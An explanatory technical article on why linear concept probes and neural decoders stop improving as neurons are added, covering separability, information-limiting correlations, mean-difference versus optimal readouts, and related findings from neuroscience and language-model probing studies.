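# Why a linear concept readout can stop improving as neurons or dimensions are added

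## What a linear readout measures and what counts as noise

A linear probe is a simple classifier that uses a weighted sum of a neural network's internal activity to predict whether the input contains some concept, for example whether a sentence is true or a photograph shows a horse. Neuroscientists apply the same tool, usually called a linear decoder, to recordings of brain cells to work out what an animal is looking at. In both fields, a readout doesn't always improve as it draws on more neurons, even though the errors of individual neurons should average out. One proposed reason, which neuroscientists have argued about since the 1990s, is that the neurons share some variability that looks exactly like a change in the concept, so no choice of weights can average it away.

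An artificial neural network processes its input in a sequence of layers. Each layer consists of neurons, and each neuron produces one number per input, called its activation. A layer's width is its number of neurons, so a layer of width 1,000 turns every input into a list of 1,000 numbers, or equivalently a point in a 1,000-dimensional space. In language models, researchers often probe the "residual stream", a running total to which each layer adds its output. Its entries are not strictly neurons, but the same mathematics applies.

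To build a probe, a researcher collects inputs with and without the concept, records the activations they cause in one layer, and fits one weight per neuron plus a constant. If the weighted sum plus the constant is above zero, the probe predicts that the concept is present. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) fitted probes of this kind for 148 concepts, such as "building" and "dog", in the image classifier ResNet50, using 50 images with each concept and 50 without. Developers of language models want to use probes to monitor for harmful requests with little compute. In *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, Wu and Wei (2026) tested two designs, the simpler of which reads one layer at the last token (word fragment) of the prompt. This probe has 3,584 weights on the 7-billion-parameter version of the language model Qwen2.5.

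### Separability, and two neurons by hand

Two quantities determine how well a weighted sum of activations can detect a concept. The concept direction δ is the average activation vector of examples with the concept minus the average of those without it. The within-class covariance Σ is a matrix, with one row and one column per neuron, that records how activations vary and co-vary among examples with the same label. The simplest theory assumes Σ is the same for both classes.

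For any weights w, the two classes end up a distance wᵀδ apart on the probe's output, and the output varies within each class with variance wᵀΣw. A good readout makes the squared gap large relative to the variance. The weights that do this best are proportional to Σ⁻¹δ, and the ratio they reach is the separability,

d′² = δᵀΣ⁻¹δ.

Substituting w = Σ⁻¹δ confirms this: the gap and the variance both equal δᵀΣ⁻¹δ, so the squared gap divided by the variance does too. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, (wᵀδ)² ≤ (wᵀΣw)(δᵀΣ⁻¹δ), shows that no w gives a larger ratio. A d′ of 2 means the class averages lie two standard deviations apart along the best axis.

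Neuroscientists often study continuous variables, such as the direction of a moving pattern, that don't divide naturally into two classes. For these they use linear Fisher information, which replaces δ with the rate at which the average response changes with the variable. Kafashan, Jaffe and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling of sensory information in large neural populations*, extend it to widely separated stimuli by dividing d′² by the squared difference between them. If d′ is 3 for two patterns that drift in directions 45 degrees apart, the information is 9/45², or about 0.0044 per squared degree.

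With two neurons the whole calculation fits on a line. Let each neuron have variance 1 among same-label examples, and let ρ be the correlation between them. Then

d′² = (δ₁² − 2ρδ₁δ₂ + δ₂²) / (1 − ρ²).

Suppose the concept raises both neurons by 1. If they are uncorrelated, d′² is 2, and each neuron contributes 1. If ρ is 0.8, d′² is 0.4/0.36, or 1.11, so the second neuron adds only 0.11. It adds so little because the two neurons tend to rise together even without the concept, and the concept also makes them rise together.

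Suppose the concept raises the first neuron by 1 and leaves the second unchanged. The second neuron is useless by itself, but with ρ at 0.8, adding it raises d′² from 1 to 2.78. The best weights are proportional to (1, −0.8), so the probe subtracts 0.8 times the second activation from the first. This leaves the gap at 1 and cuts the variance from 1 to 0.36. If the concept instead raises one neuron by 1 and lowers the other by 1, d′² is 10. The correlation is 0.8 in all three cases. Whether it hurts depends on whether the shared variability points along δ, not just on the size of the correlation.

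A simpler alternative is the mean-difference readout, which uses δ itself as the weights and ignores Σ. When only the first neuron responds to the concept, this readout uses only that neuron and stays at 1. It matches the optimal readout only if δ is an eigenvector of Σ, meaning a direction that Σ stretches without turning. *A ROAD to Classification in High Dimensional Space* (2010) states the same condition for a rule that ignores correlations, and gives an example where that rule misclassifies 30.9% of cases and the optimal rule misclassifies 6.7%.

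How much this matters in language models seems to vary by task. Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Choose Sides*, gave models conflicting instructions from the developer and the user, and probed for which side the model would obey. On Llama-3.1-8B, the mean-difference readout reached a peak balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on the two classes) of 0.81, and the readout with Σ⁻¹ reached 0.97. The peaks come from different layers, 14 and 26, so the difference may not be due to Σ⁻¹ alone. But the two weight vectors were also nearly perpendicular, with an average cosine similarity of 0.022 across layers.

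Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Manifold*, found close to the opposite. They compressed the activations of 11 language models to a few dimensions and probed them for whether an answer to a question was correct. Comparing an example's distances to the two class averages came within 0.02 of a trained probe's AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a random example with the concept above a random one without it. They attribute this to the classes differing in their means but not in their covariances. That can't be the full explanation, because when the covariances are equal, Σ⁻¹δ is optimal and δ generally is not. Their result also requires δ to lie close to an eigenvector of Σ within the compressed space.

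A linear readout detects only information that appears in the class averages. The average responses of neurons in the primary visual cortex (V1), the first cortical stage of vision, vary with the orientation of an edge, so a weighted sum of those responses can recover orientation. Kanitscheider, Coen-Cagli and colleagues (2015) point out in *Measuring Fisher Information Accurately in Correlated Neural Populations* that the same neurons also carry information about faces, but that extracting it takes elaborate nonlinear processing. A low d′² therefore doesn't show that the information is absent.

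### What counts as noise

In a brain, noise is the variation in responses from one trial to the next when an experimenter shows the same stimulus many times. Kafashan and colleagues showed mice a set of drifting striped patterns, each hundreds of times, and Σ for a given pattern is the covariance of the responses over its repeats. Azeredo da Silveira and Rieke (2021), in *The geometry of information coding in correlated neural populations*, define noise by this procedure alone and note that the variation may come from purely deterministic dynamics, such as interference from activity unrelated to the stimulus.

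An ordinary artificial network gives the same activations every time it processes the same input. Its noise would therefore be zero if measured across repeats of one input, as neuroscientists measure it, and any two inputs with different activations would be perfectly separable. But a probe for truth has to work on all true and false sentences, and true sentences differ from each other in topic, length and style, all of which change the activations. In a network, Σ measures this variation among inputs with the same label.

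Balp-Straffon and colleagues built their prompts by combining 41 pairs of incompatible constraints (answer in JSON or in plain prose, for example) with 50 tasks and 25 combinations of writing styles. Two prompts with the label "followed the user" may therefore have almost nothing else in common.

In a network, Σ depends on the dataset as well as the model. Wu and Wei test probes for truth on short statements covering 37 kinds of fact, from birthplaces to political parties. Keeping only the birthplaces would probably give a smaller Σ and a higher d′² without any change to the model. Results from the brain similarly depend on which stimulus the experimenter repeats, but researchers have much more freedom to choose what counts as "noise" in a network, where it is whatever variation the dataset includes.

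The choice of data affects δ too. Anything that varies among same-label examples enters Σ, while anything that differs on average between the classes enters δ, whether or not it belongs to the concept. In the study by Balp-Straffon and colleagues, constraint type enters both. A classifier given no activations, only the constraint, the styles and which side gave which instruction, predicted the outcome with a balanced accuracy of 0.80. In a more extreme example, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues collected images that a probe had wrongly flagged as containing a concept, and trained a second probe to detect those images. The second probe was never trained on the concept, yet it classified the concept with 74% accuracy on average, against 81% for the standard probes.

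Wu and Wei limit this by building their datasets from pairs that differ only in the words that decide the label, such as "Bruce Darnell served in United States Army" and the same sentence with "United States Marine Corps". Pairing keeps topic out of δ because both classes contain the same topics in the same proportions, but topic remains in Σ because the pairs cover many subjects. Cho and colleagues checked answer length separately and found that a probe given only the length scored an AUROC of 0.54, barely above the 0.5 of guessing.

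### Three things called "adding dimensions"

The claim that a probe stops improving as dimensions are added can refer to three different experiments.

The way of adding dimensions closest to neuroscience is to add more neurons from the same layer. The network stays fixed, and the researcher fits a probe on 100 randomly chosen neurons, then on 200, and so on up to the full width. If δ and Σ are known exactly, d′² cannot fall as neurons are added, because the optimal readout can give a new neuron zero weight. Whether d′² keeps rising depends on the variability the neurons share.

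One can also let the probe read every neuron but restrict it to a few directions, and then allow it more of them. Often these are principal components, the axes along which activations vary most. Thompson (2026), in *How Much Data is Enough?*, writes separability as a sum over the principal components of Σ,

d′² = α₁²/λ₁ + α₂²/λ₂ + …,

where αₖ is the length of δ along component k and λₖ is the variance there. The two-neuron example with δ = (1, 0) and ρ = 0.8 has components with variances 1.8 and 0.2, and they contribute 0.28 and 2.5. Nine tenths of the separability sits in the component with the least variance, which a probe restricted to the leading component would miss. The full sum equals the d′² of the whole layer, so a curve that flattens before the end shows that the remaining directions of this layer add little. It is no evidence about what more neurons would do.

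Cho and colleagues ran a version of this with directions chosen for their covariance with the label. In all 11 models, AUROC peaked at between two and eight directions and then fell. For the smallest model, GPT-2, it fell from 0.76 at three directions to 0.62 at 32. Every term in Thompson's sum is zero or positive, so adding directions could not have lowered AUROC if the weights were exact. The probes estimated their weights from a limited number of labelled examples, and the extra directions gave them more noise to fit.

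The third experiment compares separate models of different widths, such as Wu and Wei's 20 models from five families. Training gives each model its own δ and Σ, so a wider model can have a lower d′². Width is also rarely the only difference between models. Across the GPT-2 models that Cho and colleagues probed, AUROC rose from 0.80 at 124 million parameters to 0.84 at 774 million, but the number of layers also rose, from 12 to 36.

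### Why accuracy can look flat while separability grows

Most papers on probes report accuracy or AUROC. Both have a maximum of 1, and near it, large differences in separability produce only small differences in the score.

If the activations in each class follow a Gaussian distribution with the same covariance, the conversion from d′ to accuracy and AUROC is exact. The optimal readout's outputs then form two bell curves with centres d′ standard deviations apart. If the classes are equally common, the best threshold is halfway between the centres, so accuracy is Φ(d′/2), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. *High-Dimensional Data Analysis for Elliptically Symmetric Distributions* (2026) proves the equivalent statement for the error rate. AUROC compares two random examples, one from each class. In units of the within-class standard deviation, the difference between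 their scores has mean d′ and variance 2, so AUROC is Φ(d′/√2).

| d′² | Accuracy | AUROC | Errors per 10,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69.1% | 0.760 | 3,085 |
| 2 | 76.0% | 0.841 | 2,398 |
| 4 | 84.1% | 0.921 | 1,587 |
| 8 | 92.1% | 0.977 | 786 |
| 16 | 97.7% | 0.998 | 228 |
| 32 | 99.8% | 0.99997 | 23 |

If every neuron in a layer is independent of the others and adds 0.01 to d′², then d′² has no ceiling as neurons are added. A probe on 100 of these neurons is 69.1% accurate, rising to 84.1% with 400, 97.7% with 1,600 and 99.8% with 3,200. Accuracy appears to level off by 1,600 neurons, although the second 1,600 add exactly as much to d′² as the first. Each equal increase in d′² raises accuracy by less than the one before, so even a probe at 60% would show diminishing returns.

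If a layer's separability stopped at 16, its accuracy would stay at 97.7%. On a test set of 200 images, the size that Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues used, that layer would make about five errors, while the layer with unlimited separability would make zero or one.

In real recordings too, accuracy can level off while information keeps growing. Kafashan and colleagues shuffled the trials separately for each neuron, which removes the correlations between neurons but leaves each neuron's own responses intact. Information grew linearly with the number of neurons in the shuffled data and more slowly in the original data. The fraction of correct discriminations levelled off in both, which hid the linear growth in the shuffled data.

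Wu and Wei had the same problem when they compared models of different sizes, so they plotted 1 − AUROC on a logarithmic scale. For the truth task, AUROC across seven sizes of Qwen2.5 flattens as it approaches 1, while 1 − AUROC falls along a straight line from 0.18 at 0.5 billion parameters to 0.056 at 72 billion. Under the Gaussian formula, this would be a threefold rise in d′², from about 1.7 to 5.1. This estimate is rough because the probe combines all layers and takes the maximum over tokens, so its scores may not be Gaussian.

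d′ can also be calculated from the AUROC, as √2 times its z-score, the point at which Φ equals the AUROC. The balanced accuracies of 0.81 and 0.97 that Balp-Straffon and colleagues report correspond to d′² values of about 3 and 14, if balanced accuracy is taken as Φ(d′/2). *Methods to integrate multinormals and compute classification measures* (2020) shows that when the two classes have unequal variances, the AUROC formula still gives a meaningful index, based on the average of the two variances, but this index no longer determines the best achievable accuracy. Converting accuracy or AUROC to d′² is also unreliable when a probe is nearly perfect. A probe that makes no errors on its test set has an estimated d′² of infinity, and a single error would bring the estimate down to an ordinary value. For such probes it is safer to calculate d′² directly from δ and Σ, provided there are enough examples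 to estimate both.

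## Theory: noise along the concept direction cannot be averaged away

If each neuron's noise is independent of the others', every entry of Σ off the diagonal is zero, and separability splits into one term per neuron:

d′² = δ₁²/σ₁² + δ₂²/σ₂² + … ,

where σᵢ² is the variance of neuron i. This is why the independent neurons in the earlier example, which added 0.01 each, had no ceiling. So long as new neurons are on average as informative as the old ones, a ceiling can only come from variability that neurons share.

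### How theorists found the harmful correlation

Single neurons often detect small changes in a stimulus about as well as a trained observer does, even though the observer has a great many neurons to pool. In *Correlated neuronal discharge rate and its implications for psychophysical performance* (1994), Zohary, Shadlen and Newsome investigated why the observer isn't far better. They recorded pairs of neurons in area MT, a region of the macaque's visual cortex that responds to motion, and found that the responses of neurons with similar preferences varied together from trial to trial.

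The effect on a plain average is easy to calculate. If N neurons each have variance σ² and every pair has correlation ρ, the variance of their average is

σ²[1 + ρ(N − 1)]/N.

When ρ is 0.1, the variance of the average is 0.19σ² for ten neurons and 0.109σ² for a hundred, and it never falls below 0.1σ². Averaging can therefore raise separability to at most ten times that of one neuron, which corresponds to a d′ about 3.2 times as large. Estimates of ρ in MT were between 0.1 and 0.2, which led Shadlen and Newsome to suggest that coding stops improving beyond about 100 neurons.

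Abbott and Dayan (1999), in *The Effect of Correlated Variability on the Accuracy of a Population Code*, objected that a brain doesn't have to average. If a readout adds half the neurons and subtracts the other half, the shared fluctuation cancels, and the variance becomes σ²(1 − ρ)/N, which keeps falling as neurons are added. The readout still needs a signal that survives the subtraction, and it has one whenever the neurons respond differently to the stimulus. For large N, their result in the notation used here is

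d′² ≈ N · Var(δᵢ) / [σ²(1 − ρ)],

where Var(δᵢ) measures how much the concept's effect differs from neuron to neuron.

Suppose ρ is 0.1, every neuron has variance 1, and the concept raises every neuron by 0.2. A thousand neurons give a d′² of 0.40, and more neurons add almost nothing. If the concept instead raises half of them by 0.1 and the other half by 0.3, the average effect is the same, but a thousand neurons give a d′² of 11.5 and each further neuron adds about 0.011. *Limits of optimal decoding under synaptic coarse-tuning* (2026) derives the weights that achieve this higher value in a similar model. In a large population, each neuron's weight is proportional to the difference between its selectivity and the population average, so the weights sum to zero and the common fluctuation cancels.

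Real correlations are not uniform, though, and tend to be stronger between neurons with similar preferences. Abbott and Dayan also modelled a version of this, and found that information still grew linearly unless the range of the correlations grew with the population. Two years later, Sompolinsky and colleagues let correlation vary smoothly with the neurons' positions and found that the information in the average responses levelled off. Shamir and Sompolinsky summarise this result in *Correlation Codes in Neuronal Populations*.

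The two results appear to conflict mainly because "adding neurons" means something different in each. If the correlation between two neurons depends on how similar their preferred orientations are, fitting more neurons into the same 180 degrees increases the number of neighbours each one is strongly correlated with. The range of the correlations, counted in neurons, therefore grows with N, which is the exception Abbott and Dayan allowed for.

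Kohn, Coen-Cagli and colleagues (2016), in *Correlations and Neuronal Population Information*, illustrate the difference between uniform correlation and correlation between neighbours. When neurons are ordered by preferred orientation, their responses to an edge form a hill centred on the edge's true orientation. Uniformly correlated noise raises or lowers the whole hill without moving it. Noise correlated between neighbours raises one patch of neurons at a time. If that patch is slightly to one side of the centre, the hill appears to shift, just as it would if the edge had rotated slightly.

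Even this case depended on the artificial assumption that neurons' response curves differ only in where they peak. When theorists let the curves also differ in height and shape, as they do in most brain areas, information could again grow without limit.

Moreno-Bote and colleagues (2014) identified the component of the noise that stops the growth whatever the shape of the response curves. This component is the part of Σ proportional to δδᵀ, which adds a covariance proportional to δᵢδⱼ between neurons i and j. They called such correlations differential because, for a small change in a continuous variable, δ is the derivative of the average responses. In the earlier models, correlation between neighbours stopped the growth because, with identical response curves, it contains some of this component.

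Kohn and colleagues compare the effect of differential correlations to that of an experimenter secretly rotating the stimulus a little on every trial. The rotation makes the observer's estimates worse, no matter how many neurons are used, because the neurons are responding to a different orientation. Differential correlations have the same effect even when the stimulus stays the same.

### Deriving the ceiling

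Suppose each example's activations are the average for its class, plus noise of any ordinary kind with covariance Σ₀, plus zδ. Here z is a random number with mean 0 and variance ε, drawn afresh for each example and shared by all neurons. If z is 0.5, every neuron moves half as far as it would if the concept appeared. The within-class covariance is then

Σ = Σ₀ + εδδᵀ.

For a readout with weights w, the squared gap between the classes is (wᵀδ)² and the variance within each class is wᵀΣ₀w + ε(wᵀδ)². Dividing the variance by the squared gap gives the reciprocal of the readout's separability:

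wᵀΣ₀w/(wᵀδ)² + ε.

Better weights and more neurons can shrink the left-hand term but not ε, because any weights that pick up the concept pick up z in the same proportion. So no linear readout can have a separability above 1/ε.

The exact value for the optimal readout takes one more step. Write I for its separability and I₀ = δᵀΣ₀⁻¹δ for what its separability would be without the shared term. The Sherman–Morrison identity gives the inverse of a matrix after the addition of a term like εδδᵀ:

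Σ⁻¹ = Σ₀⁻¹ − εΣ₀⁻¹δδᵀΣ₀⁻¹/(1 + εI₀).

Multiplying by δᵀ on the left and δ on the right turns each Σ₀⁻¹ between two δs into I₀:

I = I₀ − εI₀²/(1 + εI₀) = I₀/(1 + εI₀).

*Population coding under the scale invariance of high-dimensional noise* (Moosavi, Hindupur and Shimazaki, 2026) gives the same formula for linear Fisher information. As I₀ grows, I rises toward the ceiling I∞ = 1/ε. If I₀ levels off, the limit is lower.

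Multiplying the identity by δ on the right only gives the optimal weights, and these turn out to be

Σ⁻¹δ = Σ₀⁻¹δ/(1 + εI₀).

The weights of a perfectly fitted readout point in the same direction with or without the differential correlations, because the readout has no way to subtract the noise they add. In the earlier example of two neurons where only one responded to the concept, the probe could use the other neuron to measure the noise. This requires a direction in which the noise varies and the concept doesn't.

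If the neurons' remaining noise is private and each contributes c on average, I₀ is cN, and the formula becomes

1/I = 1/(cN) + 1/I∞.

The error variance of the best linear estimate of the concept, in units of the squared gap, is 1/I. The part due to noise private to each neuron shrinks as 1/(cN), and the rest stays constant at 1/I∞, so I cannot exceed I∞. Reaching half of that ceiling takes N = I∞/c neurons, reaching 95% takes 19·I∞/c, and reaching 99% takes 99·I∞/c, about five times as many as 95%.

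If I₀ is proportional to N, the formula makes 1/I a straight-line function of 1/N, and one can estimate the ceiling by fitting that line to data. Moosavi and colleagues warn that a good fit can't establish a ceiling by itself, because I₀ need not be proportional to N and ε is unknown. They also point out that Moreno-Bote and colleagues had proved only for specific covariances that differential correlations are the sole cause of a ceiling, and they extend the proof to neurons sampled from a fixed population.

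### A ceiling from correlations of 0.01

Suppose each neuron has private variance 1 and shifts by 0.2 when the concept appears, so c is 0.04, and suppose ε is 0.25, so I∞ is 4. If the noise is Gaussian and the classes are equally common, as before, separability and accuracy grow as follows.

| Neurons | d′², private noise only | Accuracy | d′², with shared noise | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
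| 10 | 0.4 | 62.4% | 0.36 | 61.8% |
| 100 | 4 | 84.1% | 2.00 | 76.0% |
| 1,000 | 40 | 99.9% | 3.64 | 83.0% |
| 1,900 | 76 | >99.99% | 3.80 | 83.5% |
| 10,000 | 400 | >99.99% | 3.96 | 84.0% |

With the shared noise, accuracy never exceeds 84.1%. The population reaches half the ceiling at 100 neurons and 95% of it at 1,900. Increasing the population from 1,000 neurons to 10,000 raises accuracy by one percentage point.

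The shared noise that limits the readout is small in any one neuron. Its variance is εδᵢ² = 0.25 × 0.04 = 0.01, compared with 1 for private noise, so the correlation between two neurons is 0.01/1.01, or about 0.01 (about −0.01 if the concept raises one neuron and lowers the other). But shared noise shifts all the neurons together along the concept direction δ, so its variance in that direction grows with the number of neurons N. It is 0.01N, while the variance of private noise stays at 1. The two are equal at 100 neurons, and at 1,000 the shared variance is ten times larger.

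When the pairwise correlation is small, it is roughly c/I∞, so a higher ceiling means an even smaller correlation. If I∞ were 16 in this example, the correlation would be 0.0025.

That makes differential correlations very hard to detect in pairs of neurons. The standard error of a correlation measured over n repeats is about 1/√n, so detecting a correlation of 0.01 in one pair at two standard errors takes about 40,000 repeats. Averaging over many pairs doesn't isolate differential correlations, because other sources of noise can also correlate the neurons. Kohn and colleagues put typical average correlations in the cortex at 0.01 to 0.2, and most of that may be harmless.

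Small recordings are also misleading about how correlations affect information. With ten neurons, the shared noise in the table lowers d′² only from 0.40 to 0.36, so an experimenter might reasonably conclude that correlations hardly matter. With 1,000 neurons, the shared noise lowers d′² elevenfold. Kohn and colleagues show a simulated population in which removing the correlations reduces information when there are tens of neurons but increases it when the population is large.

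Measuring the general pattern of correlations and simulating a bigger population from it does not work either. In another of their examples, the true information levels off. They then keep half the entries of the covariance matrix and fill in the rest by resampling the measured values, preserving the tendency of similar neurons to correlate more strongly. The information calculated from this matrix does not level off, because the resampling removed a small component that needed to be precisely aligned with δ.

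This leaves indirect tests. One is to record enough neurons to see whether information levels off, which Kohn and colleagues thought might require recording thousands at once. Another is to compare fluctuations in single neurons with the animal's choices. Pitkow and colleagues (2015) did this and found evidence of differential correlations in areas that process balance and self-motion.

### Where the shared noise comes from

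So far z has been an assumption. One simple way it could arise is through an error in the signal before it reaches the neurons. Thousands of neurons would then vary in exactly the pattern that a change in the stimulus produces, which would be unlikely to happen by coincidence.

Suppose a small group of neurons estimates an edge's orientation with error z and passes the estimate to a large population downstream. Each downstream neuron then responds to the wrong orientation, and its response shifts by z times its sensitivity to orientation. The population response shifts by zδ, where δ is the vector of these sensitivities. This adds εδδᵀ to the covariance, where ε is the variance of z. *Ambiguous signals and efficient codes* (2025) similarly separates two sources of noise. Each output has independent noise when the intermediate signal is held fixed, but fluctuations in that signal are common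 to all the outputs.

In the example above, 100 independent upstream neurons contributing 0.04 each would give a total d′² of 4. A downstream population that inherited their error would have the ceiling shown in the table, and 10,000 downstream neurons would recover 99% of the upstream d′².

More generally, by the data processing inequality, no processing of a signal can increase the information it carries about its source. V1 has considerably more neurons than there are cells carrying signals out of the retina. If information in V1 kept growing in proportion to the number of neurons, it would eventually exceed what the retina had sent. *Inferring decoding strategies for multiple correlated neural populations* uses this to argue against models in which cortical information grows without limit, since the cortex inherits the noise in its input along with the signal.

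The inequality applies to all information, including information that a linear readout would miss. A nonlinear step can turn a difference in the input's variance, for example, into a difference in average activity, which a linear readout can detect. Linear separability can therefore rise from one stage to the next, within the limit set by the total information in the input.

Information lost between processing stages can also lower the limit. Kohn and colleagues imagine a variable that many independent neurons encode, only one of which projects to the next area. However large that area is, it can't hold more information about the variable than the one neuron provides. Real circuits lose less than this, but many of the brain's computations are probably suboptimal, and later stages can't recover the information that earlier ones discard.

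Contrary to a common counterargument, the brain cannot remove all correlations when its input carries limited information, because the information would then grow past what came in. Some correlation has to remain, although it may be as small as the 0.01 in the example. In networks where inhibition closely tracks excitation, two neurons can receive a great deal of common input and still fire almost independently. Renart and colleagues (2010) showed that correlations vanish as such a network grows, but their network received input from N independent neurons, so the input's information also grew with N and did not impose a fixed limit.

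Kanitscheider, Coen Cagli and Pouget (2015) built this idea into a model of V1 in *Origin of information-limiting noise correlations*. Their network optimally extracts orientation from a noisy image, but its information still levels off as neurons are added because the image contains limited information about orientation. The model also reproduces a broad range of measured correlations and is consistent with how finely observers can discriminate orientations. It does this without random activity inside the network, changes in the state of the cortex or wiring errors.

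Observers may be no better than they are because noise enters before the cortex can pool anything, which is one possible answer to the puzzle that Zohary and colleagues started from. The model shows that noisy input is enough to explain the data, but not that it is the actual cause. Kanitscheider and colleagues found that poor connectivity and internal fluctuations could lower the ceiling by similar amounts when the input is limited. These would leave different patterns of correlation, so experiments could in principle tell them apart. The bottleneck argument also doesn't establish how many neurons it takes to get near the ceiling. If I∞ is large enough compared with c, a real brain area could have too few neurons to get near it.

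The most conspicuous correlations in the cortex may contribute little to the ceiling on readout accuracy. Much of the shared variability consists of global fluctuations, in which many neurons become more or less active together. For orientation, these fluctuations change the height of the hill of population activity but not its position, so by themselves they don't limit accuracy. They may limit accuracy for visual contrast, because higher contrast also raises the activity of most neurons, so a global fluctuation looks much like the signal.

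Global fluctuations can still lower an existing ceiling, as Kohn and colleagues report, citing Kanitscheider and colleagues. As a simplified example, suppose a random gain with mean 1 and variance v multiplies every response, independently of the inherited error z. The gain also multiplies the error, and the mean of the squared gain is 1 + v, so the shared term becomes ε(1 + v)δδᵀ. The ceiling falls from 1/ε to 1/[ε(1 + v)]. If the gain has a standard deviation of 0.4, a ceiling of 4 drops to about 3.4. Attention might improve perception partly by damping these fluctuations, but even a perfectly steady gain would only restore the ceiling to 4.

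## Theory: which shared variability imposes a ceiling and which does not

A large correlation may impose no ceiling. Global fluctuations, for example, don't impose one on the readout of orientation. Suppose every neuron has variance 1 among same-label examples, every pair of neurons has a correlation of 0.1, and the concept shifts each neuron's average activation by 0.2, some up and others down. This noise is equivalent to a common fluctuation with variance 0.1, which moves all the neurons together, plus independent noise in each neuron with variance 0.9. Below, we keep this noise fixed and change only which neurons shift up and which shift down.

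### The same noise with and without a ceiling

If the concept raises every neuron, N neurons reach a separability of

d′² = 0.04N/(0.9 + 0.1N),

which approaches the 0.4 of the earlier example, or an accuracy of 62.4%. The common fluctuation moves the neurons exactly as the concept does, so it is a differential correlation, with ε = 0.1/0.04 = 2.5. Nine neurons already reach half the ceiling. As a general rule, Azeredo da Silveira and Rieke put the point where a uniform correlation c begins to limit such a population at about 1/c neurons.

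If the concept instead raises the activity of half the neurons and lowers that of the other half, subtracting one half's total from the other's cancels the shared noise and leaves only the private noise. Then d′² is 0.04N/0.9, which grows with N without a ceiling and reaches 44.4 at 1,000 neurons. This is slightly higher than the 40 that 1,000 independent neurons with the same variance would reach, because the subtraction removes the shared tenth of each neuron's variance.

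Most concepts probably fall between these two cases. Abbott and Dayan derived an exact formula for uniform correlation, which for neurons with variance 1 rearranges to

d′² = N·Var(δᵢ)/(1 − ρ) + N·mean(δᵢ)²/(1 − ρ + ρN).

The first term is the approximation given earlier for large N. The second comes from the shift the neurons have in common and cannot exceed mean(δᵢ)²/ρ. If the concept raises 60% of the neurons and lowers 40%, the shifts have a mean of 0.04 and a variance of 0.0384. The common shift contributes at most 0.016, but a thousand neurons still reach 42.7 because their shifts differ.

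With uniform correlation, even slight differences in how much the concept raises each neuron's response eventually remove the ceiling. Suppose the concept raises responses by 0.2 on average, with a standard deviation across neurons of 0.0063, or about 3%. Then d′² seems to level off at first, rising only from 0.37 with 100 neurons to 0.44 with 1,000, but it reaches 0.84 with 10,000 and 4.8 with 100,000.

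Abbott and Dayan considered perfect uniformity unrealistic because neurons almost always differ somewhat in their preferences. *The Effect of Correlated Neuronal Firing and Neuronal Heterogeneity on Population Coding* examines these differences in the guinea pig's inferior colliculus, part of the auditory system, where neurons respond to how similar the sounds at the two ears are. If all these neurons were identical, only a shared rise or fall in their activity would carry information, and uniform correlations add the most noise to that pattern.

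### When the ceiling belongs to the probe

The optimal readout of the 60/40 population has no ceiling, but the mean-difference readout of the same neurons does. The table gives d′² for each case.

| Neurons | All raised | Half raised, half lowered | 60/40 split, optimal readout | 60/40 split, mean-difference readout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.21 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.43 |
| 100 | 0.37 | 4.4 | 4.3 | 3.1 |
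| 1,000 | 0.40 | 44 | 43 | 8.2 |
| 10,000 | 0.40 | 444 | 427 | 9.8 |
| Limit | 0.4 | none | none | 10 |

The mean-difference readout gives a weight of 0.2 to each neuron that the concept raises and −0.2 to each neuron that it lowers. There are more positive weights than negative ones, and they sum to 0.04N, so the common fluctuation adds a variance of 0.1 × (0.04N)² to the output. The gap between the classes is also 0.04N, so the squared gap can never exceed ten times the variance. The optimal weights, which for a large population are proportional to 0.16 and −0.24, sum to zero, so the common fluctuation cancels out.

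The two sets of weights have a cosine similarity of 0.98, but with 10,000 neurons and Gaussian noise, the mean-difference readout misclassifies about 6% of examples and the optimal readout almost none. When a mean-difference probe stops improving, the activations may still contain information that a different weighted sum could use.

Researchers have other reasons for using the mean difference in language models. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) distinguishes a "filter", the direction from which a concept is easiest to read, from a "pattern", the direction in which activations move when the concept changes. It argues that the pattern, which is the mean difference, specifies a concept better. *The Geometry of Truth* (2023) finds that mean-difference probes for whether a statement is true are about as accurate as logistic regression and identify directions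 with more causal influence on the model's output. Despite these advantages, a mean-difference readout can still reach a ceiling like the one in the table.

A readout can avoid that ceiling without using the full covariance. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) studies a family of directions between the optimal and mean-difference readouts, with a constant λ that sets how strongly the covariance affects the direction. In the 60/40 example, adding λ = 1 to every neuron's variance before inverting Σ doubles those variances but lowers d′² by less than 0.1% at 1,000 neurons. *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (2026) describes a probe that keeps each neuron's variance and ignores every correlation. Since all the variances in the example are 1, that probe is the mean-difference readout and stops at 10. If it used a tenth of each true correlation,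 it would reach 41.4 with 1,000 neurons. All these figures assume that Σ is known exactly.

### Varied response curves and helpful correlations

Neurons tuned to a continuous variable, such as direction of motion, don't divide neatly into two groups. In the earlier models where the neurons' response curves differed only in where they peak, δ forms a smooth wave when the neurons are arranged by preferred direction. Smoothly varying correlations make the noise strongest along such waves, so information levelled off as neurons were added.

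If each neuron's curve has a random height, δ becomes jagged while the noise stays mostly smooth. A readout can then use the jagged part of δ, with weights that vary rapidly from neuron to neuron, so that the shared noise mostly cancels. Azeredo da Silveira and Rieke compare this to interference between waves.

The rate at which information grows depends on how much of the signal is jagged. Let κ be the fraction of the squared signal in the jagged part, with each neuron's signal measured in units of its own noise, and let c be the correlation between neurons with the same preference. In a large population, information grows at κ/(1 − c) times the rate for independent neurons. If κ is 0.25 and c is 0.2, information grows at 31% of the independent rate, so the correlations slow its growth but don't impose a ceiling.

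The formula also implies that stronger correlations make a large, varied population more informative if each neuron's variance stays the same, although weak correlations can make it less informative. In the 60/40 population of 1,000 neurons, a uniform correlation of 0.01 lowers d′² from 40 to 38.9, while a correlation of 0.1 raises it to 42.7. Weak correlations mainly add noise to the shift that the neurons share, but strong ones also reduce the private noise that remains after the readout subtracts the common fluctuation.

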